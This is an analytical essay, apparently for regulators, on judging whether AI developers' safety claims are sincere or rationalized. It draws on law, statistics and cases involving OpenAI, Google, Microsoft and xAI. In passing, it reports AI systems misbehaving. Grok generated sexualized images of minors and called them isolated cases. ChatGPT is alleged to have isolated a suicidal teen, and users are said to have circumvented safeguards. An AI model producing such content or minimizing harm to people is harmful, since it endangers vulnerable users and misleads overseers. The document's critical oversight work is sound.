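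Most decisions are less clear-cut, because companies usually have several reasons at once. Wanting revenue doesn't turn a safety argument into a rationalization. Suppose the imagined developer's release committee wanted to launch in May, but asked the testers how likely they were to find something serious and would have waited if the answer had been "quite likely". The testers' answer affected the decision, even though the committee hoped for it. If the company had already signed a contract for a May launch and nobody had asked the testers, their judgment would have played no part in the decision.

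The six tests below look for traces of that difference.

### Was the reason recorded before the decision?

For the imagined developer, the overseer looks for an email or committee minutes from before the decision in which someone estimates what the remaining tests would find. Such a record shows that the reason was available to the decision-makers. If a company that documents everything has no such record, it probably came up with the reason after deciding.

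Dating the decision is the hard part. The Justice Department sent its letter in December 2017 and the Secretary of Commerce issued the decision in March 2018, so in the official papers the reason came first. According to the internal papers, the real decision came much earlier. With an AI release, the overseer should ask when turning back became expensive, which may be the day a partner signed a launch contract rather than the day a committee voted.

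This test can mislead in both directions. A company can prepare an excuse in advance, and a late reason may be legitimate, since people often start from a sound hunch and then look for the argument. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of an ice cream industry study which finds that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who assumes the study is flawed and then searches for the flaw is not rationalizing, because the suspicion was well founded. A missing record is also much weaker evidence at a ten-person start-up, which may make decisions in conversation, than at a large company.

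### What evidence would have reversed it?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for spotting rationalization. Would the person have stayed about as confident without this justification, either by finding another or by no longer trying to justify? And would the person have found the justification good enough without the preference? In the census case, the first question can almost be answered by direct observation. When one agency declined to ask for the data, the policy director looked for another, and the plan for the census question stayed the same.

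An overseer can ask a developer what result would have stopped the release. The best answer is one the developer wrote down before the tests began, such as "we will delay if the testers get past the safeguards in more than two of 100 attempts". An answer given afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the developer already knows which results didn't occur. The developer may also have set the limit so high that no realistic result could reach it. The overseer can also check whether the developer stopped earlier releases when similar results came up.

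An honest developer may struggle to answer this question when the evidence for safety is overwhelming, just as an engineer might struggle to say what would show that a footbridge can't hold one person. Schwitzgebel and Ellis present their questions as aids to diagnosis rather than as a definition. Strongly biased people sometimes give up a conclusion because they can't find plausible support for it, and habitual rationalizers sometimes find a reason that would have convinced anyone.

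Overseers should announce this question early. Kunda reports experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw the evidence.

### Do favourable and unfavourable findings meet the same standard?

In an experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and one concluding that it doesn't. Each side criticized the methods of the study it disagreed with more harshly, citing plausible problems such as small samples and missing controls. Anyone who saw only one of these criticisms might have thought it fair.

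A developer can apply a double standard without saying anything false. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time. The developer accepts every pass but repeats every failed test once, in case something went wrong, and accepts the model if it passes the second time. If the two runs are independent, a dangerous model gets through 36% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20) instead of 20%. Checking a surprising failure is reasonable, but the developer applies a double standard by never checking a pass.

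A developer may also change its standard from one release to the next. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a study of college admissions in which participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice gave more weight to a Black applicant's board scores or school grades, whichever were weaker. The overseer can check for a similar pattern by listing the tests a developer called decisive for each model and seeing whether the model always passed them.

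The main weakness of this test is that a double standard may come from experience rather than desire. A company with years of reassuring results has some reason to doubt a single alarming one. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses this as a general problem for the research, because people usually already believe what they want to be true, and so desire and prior belief produce the same pattern. The paper describes an experiment that partly addressed the problem by having some participants judge a study's methods without knowing its results. It found that desires and prior beliefs both contributed to the bias. An overseer could use this method by giving an outside expert the developer's test reports with the results blacked out, then comparing the expert's criticisms with the company's.

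### Do investors, courts and the public hear the same reason?

Suppose the imagined developer says in its launch post that the remaining tests were unlikely to find anything serious, and tells investors in a filing that it released in May to get ahead of a competitor. Both statements can be true. But if the company's lawyers later tell a court that complete outside testing is essential to its safety process, they contradict the launch post. The contradiction shows that the company didn't consistently act on either the launch post's claim or the one made in court, but not which.

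Comparing public statements with internal papers reveals more than comparing public statements with each other. The Secretary of Commerce presented the census decision as a response to a routine request from another agency, and the Court rejected that account because the department's own files contradicted it.

Differences in emphasis between audiences are weak evidence of rationalization, since lawyers fill securities filings with risks that no launch post would mention. A press office can also give every audience the same invented reason, so consistency does little to show that the reason is sincere.

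### Does each defence give up the one before?

Suppose a developer first says nobody has misused its model. When journalists find misuse, it says the users broke its terms. When researchers find that the safeguards were easy to get around, it says a rival would have released the same thing anyway. The developer abandons each defence for the next but never reconsiders the release, which suggests that the decision didn't depend on any of them.

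Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a similar pattern in Jonathan Haidt's "dumbfounding" studies. Participants condemned a taboo act in a story written to rule out the usual harms. When one reason failed, they moved on to another, until some said they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but just knew it was. Researchers still dispute how to interpret those results.

A company may also have innocent reasons for changing its defence. New facts can require a new answer, and a developer with three good reasons will turn to the second when the first fails. Lawyers routinely argue in the alternative ("there was no harm, and if there was, our client didn't cause it"), but they make all the arguments together, before anyone has refuted the first. The overseer should therefore check whether the later defence appears in the company's earlier records, and whether the company changed anything when its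 earlier defence failed.

### Did the reason ever cost the developer anything?

If a reason only ever supports what a company already wanted to do, an overseer has little to distinguish it from an excuse. A developer that says "hospitals need this model now" could have given hospitals access first or charged them less. A developer that says late-stage testing rarely finds anything should also give little weight to late-stage results that make its model look good. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that people sometimes follow arguments, and their evidence is similarly that people accept conclusions they would rather not. Some philosophers came to accept Peter Singer's case that well-off people should give away most of their wealth, though most of them would presumably have preferred to keep spending on iPhones and restaurant meals.

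An apparent sacrifice can mislead because the company may have made it for a reason other than the one it gave. A company can describe a delay as a safety measure when the model wasn't ready, or accept a small loss for good publicity. The overseer should ask what the company would have gained by ignoring its stated reason that time. A young company may never have had to choose between its stated reason and such a gain, in which case the test gives no result.

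### How US law handles institutional reasons

American courts have faced the same problem with government agencies, which don't have a single mind either. Under the basic rule, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency relied on when it acted. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganize it. The Commission found that they had acted honestly but made them surrender the shares at cost plus interest. It said it was only applying principles the courts had established, but the courts had established no such principle. The Commission then offered the Supreme Court a better argument, that managers have too much control over a reorganization to trade during one. The Court refused to uphold the order on that new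 ground.

Courts are less strict with Congress and lower courts than with agencies. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court can affirm a lower court's judgment that rests on the wrong reason. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court explained that sending a case back to a lower court that had reached the right result would be wasteful, but that no court could make a policy judgment Congress had given to the agency. The same argument applies to a developer whose safety framework assigns release decisions to a committee. If the committee never judged the risk acceptable, a good argument from the company's lawyers doesn't substitute for the committee's judgment.

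The *Chenery* rule does not test sincerity. When the case returned to the Commission, the Commission reached the same result with a new explanation, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The Court spelled out an agency's options in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), which concerned the ending of a programme that protected some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The acting secretary had given one reason, that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a successor gave three. The Court held that an agency may either elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision with new reasons, but may not attach new reasons to the old decision. Justice Kavanaugh found this odd, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, because the usual remedy for a poor explanation is to ask the same officials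 for a better one.

In the census case, the Court went further and rejected a reason that was otherwise good enough. It found the Secretary's weighing of costs and benefits reasonable, but it had more than 12,000 pages of internal material and concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court set strict limits on this kind of finding. An agency may have unstated political motives alongside its stated reason, and courts shouldn't investigate officials' thinking without a strong showing of bad faith. The Court sent the decision back for a genuine explanation, without holding that the citizenship question was unlawful. Justice Thomas objected that opponents can easily accuse any official of pretext. They can accuse any AI company just as easily, so an overseer should also want extensive internal evidence before calling a developer's reason contrived.

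Employment law tests the reasons private companies give for their decisions. Under the usual framework, from the case *McDonnell Douglas*, an employee first presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the employer then gives a legitimate reason for its decision, and the employee tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. In *Reeves v. Sanderson* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a jury that finds the employer's explanation false may infer that the employer is covering up discrimination. The false explanation is circumstantial evidence, which can be persuasive but doesn't automatically prove discrimination, because an employer might lie to hide incompetence or to spare someone embarrassment.

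An employee can also win without disproving the employer's explanation. Seyfarth Shaw's *Ismael v. Roundtree*, a law firm's summary of a December 2025 Eleventh Circuit decision, reports that the question is whether the employer meant to discriminate. Some judges want to abandon the framework, but the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it in January 2026. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) says that lower courts still disagree about whether they must use it.

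### If the reason is true, why does its origin matter?

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that a chemist may see the structure of benzene in a dream and still be right about it. Conversely, someone with a sound justification can still be rationalizing, as Schwitzgebel (2007) points out in *What is "Rationalization"?* So even if the imagined developer invented its reason after the launch, the remaining tests may still have been unlikely to find anything.

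The objection is correct, and where an overseer can check a claim directly, its origin hardly matters. Other chemists could test the structure of benzene. But an overseer often has to rely on evidence that the developer selected, and then how the developer looked for that evidence affects how strongly it supports the claim. In the example of the repeated safety test, a safe model passes a single run 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of safety. If the developer reruns the test once after a failure, the pass rates rise to 99% and 36%, and the ratio falls to 2.75. From even odds, a true report that the model passed then implies a 73% chance that it is safe, instead of 82%.

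A company that rationalizes is also hard to correct. Critics may spend months refuting its stated reason, and the company may then give another, because its real reason was never open to criticism.

A developer that finds good grounds later can still use them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this "basis shifting" and accept that it can be legitimate. The honest way to do it is to follow the second route in the *Regents* case. The company says it has new reasons and decides again, with withdrawing the model as a real option.

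### Will companies learn to pass the tests?

Some developers will adapt to these tests. The Securities and Exchange Commission won its second *Chenery* case by writing a better explanation for the same result. Shortly after the *Regents* decision, Walters (2020) doubted in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump* that the *Chenery* rule would restrain agencies for long once they had adapted to it. In terms of Bayes' rule, adaptation pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1. If 50% of rationalizing developers and 10% of honest ones now lack an early record of their reason, a missing record is evidence of rationalization. If training by lawyers cuts the first figure to 10%, the overseer will learn nothing from a missing record.

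Companies will learn to pass some of these tests sooner than others. A press office can make its public statements consistent within a month, and can learn to offer all its defences at once. It is harder to fake a commitment, written in advance, to stop if a specified result occurs, because the company has to live with it if that result does occur. Even a company that writes one only to impress the overseer gives its staff something to cite when they want a delay. Past sacrifices are harder still to fake, since the company has to have made them.

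These tests may lead companies that fear the overseer to stop writing things down, and they will make honest small developers that don't know the expected paperwork look worse than large ones with compliance departments. The overseer can reduce both problems by separately interviewing the people who took part in a decision, and by regularly checking the tests against releases that nobody contested.

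### Scoring sheet

The sheet turns each test into points, and each positive point doubles the odds that the company is rationalizing. A score of +1 means the evidence is about twice as likely if the company is rationalizing as if it is reasoning about risk, and +2 means about four times as likely. Negative scores favor risk reasoning in the same way. The phrase that 90% of rationalizers and 70% of honest developers use would earn only about a third of a point, so the sheet gives no points for wording. The points are judgments until the overseer has enough comparison cases to replace them with measured rates.

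Suppose the imagined developer's committee minutes never mention the remaining tests (+2) or any result that would have stopped the release (+1), and its staff reran only the failed tests (+1). This section's other three tests add nothing. The first two scores rest on the same minutes, so only the larger counts. Starting from even odds, the total of +3 gives odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% probability, that the developer is rationalizing.

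The scorer uses a separate sheet for each stated reason and first records the reason word for word, the accepted norm and its source, the date when the decision became hard to reverse, and their own name.

| Test | +1 or +2 | −1 or −2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the decision? | First record comes later, at a company that documents such decisions | Decision-makers weighed the reason in a dated record | Few records of any kind, or no clear decision date |
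| What would have reversed it? | No result would have, or staff went looking for a new reason when one failed | Realistic stopping result, written down before testing | Developer named a result only afterwards |
| One standard for all findings? | Staff questioned or repeated only unfavourable results | Same rules for both, set in advance | Strong earlier evidence explains the difference |
| Same reason for every audience? | Flat contradiction, especially with internal papers | Internal papers match the public reason | Only the emphasis differs, or only public statements are available |
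| Does each defence give up the last? | New defences, absent from earlier records, with no review of the decision | Company reconsidered when a reason failed | New facts, or alternatives offered together |
| Did the reason ever cost anything? | Company dropped it when it became expensive | Company followed it at a real loss | No occasion yet |

When two scores rest on the same evidence, only the larger counts toward the total. The result is "unresolved" if fewer than three tests score above or below zero, unless the internal record is as explicit as in the census case. A second person scores the sheet separately.

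| Total | Probability of rationalization, from even odds |
|---|---|
| +4 | 94% |
| +2 | 80% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 20% |
| −4 | 6% |

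## Judging claims that a release does little or no harm

A developer that denies injury may mean that it looked for harm and found none, that its model is too weak to do much harm, or that the harm would have happened anyway. These claims need different evidence, so the overseer should work out which one the developer is making before testing it.

### Five forms of the claim

Each form has a recent example:

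- "No evidence of harm." In May 2025, after reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services against civilians in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used them to target or harm people there.
- "Below our threshold." In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics said its safety framework required. The company replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.
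- "No report is due." In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it "is not a frontier model", a spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in late March, and later explained that it publishes a detailed report only once a model family is generally available.
- "An isolated incident." In January 2026, after users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to produce sexualized images of minors, Grok's account wrote of "isolated cases", according to CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*.
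- "Little marginal risk." In May 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote that GPT-4.1 "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", o3 being another OpenAI model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the post.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A review that finds no harm is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found harm if there were any. Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that a product is or isn't causing some harm. If a review that would catch the harm nine times in ten finds nothing, the probability of harm falls to 9%. If the review would catch it only one time in five, the probability falls to 44%.

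Microsoft's May 2025 statement was better than most. The company had hired an outside firm, interviewed dozens of employees and checked documents. It also volunteered that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on clouds run by other providers.

On August 6 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Microsoft's terms forbid. Microsoft ordered a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had switched off some services to Israel's defense ministry. The evidence, which included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, came from Microsoft's own business records.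 The first review could have checked records of that kind, so its weakness probably went beyond the blind spots Microsoft had listed.

An innocent explanation is that the May reviewers were looking for any harm at all, whereas the second team had a specific allegation, based partly on sources with information Microsoft couldn't get. The May statement could therefore have been honest and still have been weak evidence. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, nobody examined the ministry's stored content even in the second review, because the company protects customers' privacy.

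An overseer who hears "we found no evidence" should ask which records the reviewers searched, what they were looking for, and how often they would have found it if it were there. One way to measure their detection rate is to plant a few invented violations in the records and count how many the reviewers catch.

### The rule of three

With tests of a model, the overseer can calculate how much a clean result rules out. If the model fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

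(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a developer runs n trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer that reports no failures in 300 trials has shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a million uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

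Even then, the bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. People who want to misuse a model keep trying prompts until one works and then share it, so the failure rate on their prompts can be high even when the rate on the developer's prompts is low.

### How isolated the Grok images were

An overseer should first check who made the "isolated cases" claim, because xAI's chatbot, Grok, wrote it. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that Grok also produced a widely quoted "apology" because a user asked for one, while xAI had issued no statement for days. The overseer should record the claim as a model's output and attribute it to xAI only if someone with authority to speak for the company repeats it.

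Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as writing on January 14 that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." That may have been true, but TechRadar noted that he was answering a charge nobody had made, since the complaint was about sexualized images of minors, not nude ones.

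The best figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the group randomly sampled 20,000 images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8 and found 101 sexualized images of children. That is about 0.5% of the sample, which suggests a total of more than 23,000 among all the images Grok produced in those days. Someone checking only 300 random images would have had a 22% chance of finding none.

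In the company's defense, 99.5% of the images were not of this kind, and X restricted the feature on January 8 and again the following week. But "isolated" implies separate causes, and these cases had a common one. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which analysed some 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests, attributed the cases to a lack of guardrails.

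When the first complaints arrive, a company may know of only three or four cases and sincerely call them isolated, but at that stage it is guessing. The overseer should ask how many outputs the company has searched and whether the same request still produces the kind of output that drew the complaints.

### Thresholds and categories that move

A developer can also deny injury by showing that its model falls below the threshold at which its own rules require more protection. The overseer should then check whether the developer set and defined that threshold before the results came in.

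OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework therefore required it to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Nolan, OpenAI answered that those safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card released with the model. The dispute has legal weight because a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026.

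The strongest version of OpenAI's argument is that the safeguards exist to stop a model from pursuing its own ends over a long stretch of work, so a model that can't work alone for long doesn't need them. OpenAI tested for that ability, its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed with the result, and the company published its reading of the rule. OpenAI's thresholds have also interrupted its own work at least once. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a model called Astra after the model reached a critical cybersecurity threshold.

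The timing of the clarification counts against OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the original wording didn't look ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. But people often discover that a rule is ambiguous only when they first have to apply it, and this was the first model with a High cyber rating. An internal memo that used the narrower reading and predated the test results would largely settle the matter in OpenAI's favour.

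OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the model fell short. Perhaps the scores on those tests were so low that no precaution was needed. The overseer should ask for the scores and ask whether the tests would have detected autonomy in a model known to have it.

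### Two missing safety reports

Critics said in spring 2025 that OpenAI and Google were lowering their reporting standards. OpenAI has the better defence.

In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson cited a 2023 OpenAI post that prioritized safety testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That limit was two years old when GPT-4.1 came out, so OpenAI did not invent it to justify that release. If the limit applies, OpenAI broke no promise. TechCrunch found that OpenAI had also called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, but that is not a promise to publish one for every model.

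The spokesperson's other source, the new version of OpenAI's safety framework published that same month, was weaker. In the system card for o3, OpenAI describes o3 as the first launch under the new version, which means that GPT-4.1 came out under the old one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that the company had backed away from an earlier commitment on testing fine-tuned models and should have been clearer about it. The spokesperson may simply have cited the current document, but an overseer still has to judge a release by the version in force when it came out.

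Google's case depends on a July 2023 White House pledge. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe the pledge as a promise to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the pledge almost certainly applied to it.

On April 2 Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a model card on April 16. Fortune reported that the card was six pages long, that one governance expert called it "meager", and that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The longer report came in late June, according to Fortune (2025).

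Google's reason, stated in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is that a detailed report comes once per model family, after general availability. The best argument for this policy is that a preview keeps changing, so a full report on it could be out of date within weeks. The pledge, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, also sets no deadline.

But the label "preview" describes how finished a product is, not how many people can misuse it. The pledge covered public releases and had no exception for previews. Google's reason is therefore weaker than OpenAI's, unless Google can produce a pre-launch record showing that it already understood the pledge to exempt previews. An overseer couldn't judge from either reason whether the model was dangerous, because both are about when a company has to report.

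### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists, so its size depends on what the developer counts as already existing. Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds 5% of the time without AI, 8% of the time with the models now on the market, and 9% of the time with a new model. The developer can correctly say that the new model adds one percentage point compared with existing models, or four compared with no AI.

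Heidecke used o3 as the baseline for GPT-4.1, and the low-risk claim was justified for severe harms. OpenAI's tests put o3 below the High level in all three categories its framework tracks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Because o3 is more capable than GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 very probably falls below that level too. This inference relies on OpenAI's own ratings, and it was stronger in May than in April, because OpenAI released o3 two days after it first offered GPT-4.1 to developers.

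For everyday misuse, the natural comparison is with GPT-4o, the model many businesses would be replacing. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, set up a financial-adviser chatbot with the same instructions on both models and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. CyberScoop reports that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to stray off topic and allow intentional misuse. Results improved when the testers rewrote the instructions from scratch following OpenAI's advice, which took four to five hours. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding problems. Its result doesn't contradict Heidecke's claim, because GPT-4.1 could make a bank's chatbot easier to abuse while adding almost nothing to the risk of a catastrophe.

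The baseline also matters for harms that depend on volume. Grok's image feature appears to have added substantially to the number of sexualized fakes, even though tools for making them existed long before it took off. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, whereas one of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

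Small increases in risk add up when each release becomes the baseline for the next. If every model is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten releases is 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though the developer could truthfully say each time that the new release added little. Moving the baseline is sometimes right, because withholding a capability from the next model prevents little once that capability is freely available. The overseer should ask for both the risk added since the last release and the risk added since a fixed date. Claims that a rival would soon have released the same thing need separate treatment, because they rely on a baseline that doesn't exist yet.

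### Large effects for customers, small ones for critics

A developer that calls a model powerful when selling it and limited when defending it may be changing its assessment to suit the audience. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". At first sight, this seems inconsistent with a lack of long-range autonomy.

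The two statements could both be true, because OpenAI also wrote that users can steer the model while it works, and an hour of supervised coding differs from weeks of independent action. The overseer needs to know how many hours of unsupervised work would count as long-range autonomy, and whether the sales claim describes tasks longer than that.

The apparent conflict with GPT-4.1 is not real. OpenAI promoted it as scoring 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on a benchmark of software tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, but a model can be much better than GPT-4o without being better than o3. Google did not play down Gemini 2.5 Pro's abilities, so this test gives no reason to fault Google, although Transformer noticed that the launch announcement never mentioned safety.

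### What companies tell investors about harm

Companies listed in the United States also describe AI risks in their annual reports, where a false statement can bring lawsuits or fines. An overseer might hope that companies admit harm more frankly there than in launch posts.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for AI-related words. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then read the AI passages in 50 companies' reports, including those of the ten largest technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, job losses caused by AI or AI's environmental harm. The big technology firms tended to attribute harm to misuse by third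 parties and to describe their own systems' flaws as hypothetical.

Fifty companies is a small sample, and the researchers had no systematic measure of how vague the language was. They also didn't check whether the risks companies listed had already caused harm.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues did make that comparison in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a filing from before with one from after. They used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, and the models' labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 each (kappas of 0.92 and 0.89).

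In 950 cases (50%), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. In 845 it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 99 only after. The disclosure rate depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. But the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

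These omissions are not denials of injury. Companies are legally required to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm that costs the company nothing may not qualify. Allmendinger and colleagues say that a missing disclosure doesn't show a breach of duty. Their matching is also generous to companies, since they count a general warning about inaccurate chatbots as disclosure of a particular error. The databases depend on press coverage, and five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

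When a harm to society occurred, companies left that type of risk out of their filings 98% of the time, so an overseer should treat its omission as almost no evidence that the harm is absent. For system failures since 2024, companies left the risk out only 19% of the time, so an omission is stronger evidence.

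## Judging claims that someone else is responsible

A developer that admits harm can still blame the user, a contractor or, in 2026, the model itself. When the user is the person harmed, "he broke our terms" is both a denial of responsibility and a denial of the victim. An overseer should test the two denials together, because both shift attention from how the developer designed the product to how somebody used it.

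### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. The family alleges that as he confided in the chatbot, it isolated him from the people who loved him, and that it sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. By the family's count, reported in Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. The parents call his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but their allegations have not been proven.

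OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT caused it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot about years of earlier risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had tried to get around the safeguards. It blamed the harm partly on his "failure to heed warnings" and on other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that OpenAI cited its terms of use, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. In the most widely quoted passage, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper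 use" of the product.

A coder would label the statements about earlier risk factors and other people's failures as denials of responsibility. The "misuse" passage and the statements about unheeded warnings are denials of the victim, because they blame Adam himself.

On the same day, OpenAI published a gentler text, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The company offered "deepest sympathies" to the family and said it was "required to respond" to the allegations. It also said that the complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The post doesn't mention misuse or the terms of use. LexisNexis noted that OpenAI did not publicize the filing.

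PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing". He said that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", and that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when, the family alleges, the chatbot encouraged him.

The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

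Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Blaming users doesn't answer that charge, because it concerns OpenAI's own statements. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so an overseer should not count them as eight independent pieces of evidence.

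### What a defendant has to plead

OpenAI was right that it had to respond. A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer can lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers plead everything that might apply. Courts can also reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault, so even a defendant that expects to lose has reason to plead that the user was partly to blame.

The "misuse" sentence opens with a condition, which Futurism quotes as "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". OpenAI was arguing in the alternative. Its main position was that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death, and its fallback was that if his use of ChatGPT did, he was at least partly at fault. PC Gamer's headline left out the condition. The sentence's five near-synonyms also look more like standard legal wording than a considered judgment of a teenager.

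But although the law required OpenAI to answer, the company could have conceded some facts, left out the terms of use or tried to settle. An overseer should therefore code the filing and the post separately and give more weight to what the company volunteered. The two texts differ only in emphasis, so an overseer would learn much more from internal messages about users in crisis from before April 2025 than from comparing them.

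The overseer also needs to find a norm that OpenAI had accepted by the time Adam died. The post says the company has safeguards to help people, "especially teens", but it appeared seven months after his death. Unless OpenAI had made a similar promise before he died, the answer is a legal defence and not a neutralization.

### Four questions about shifted blame

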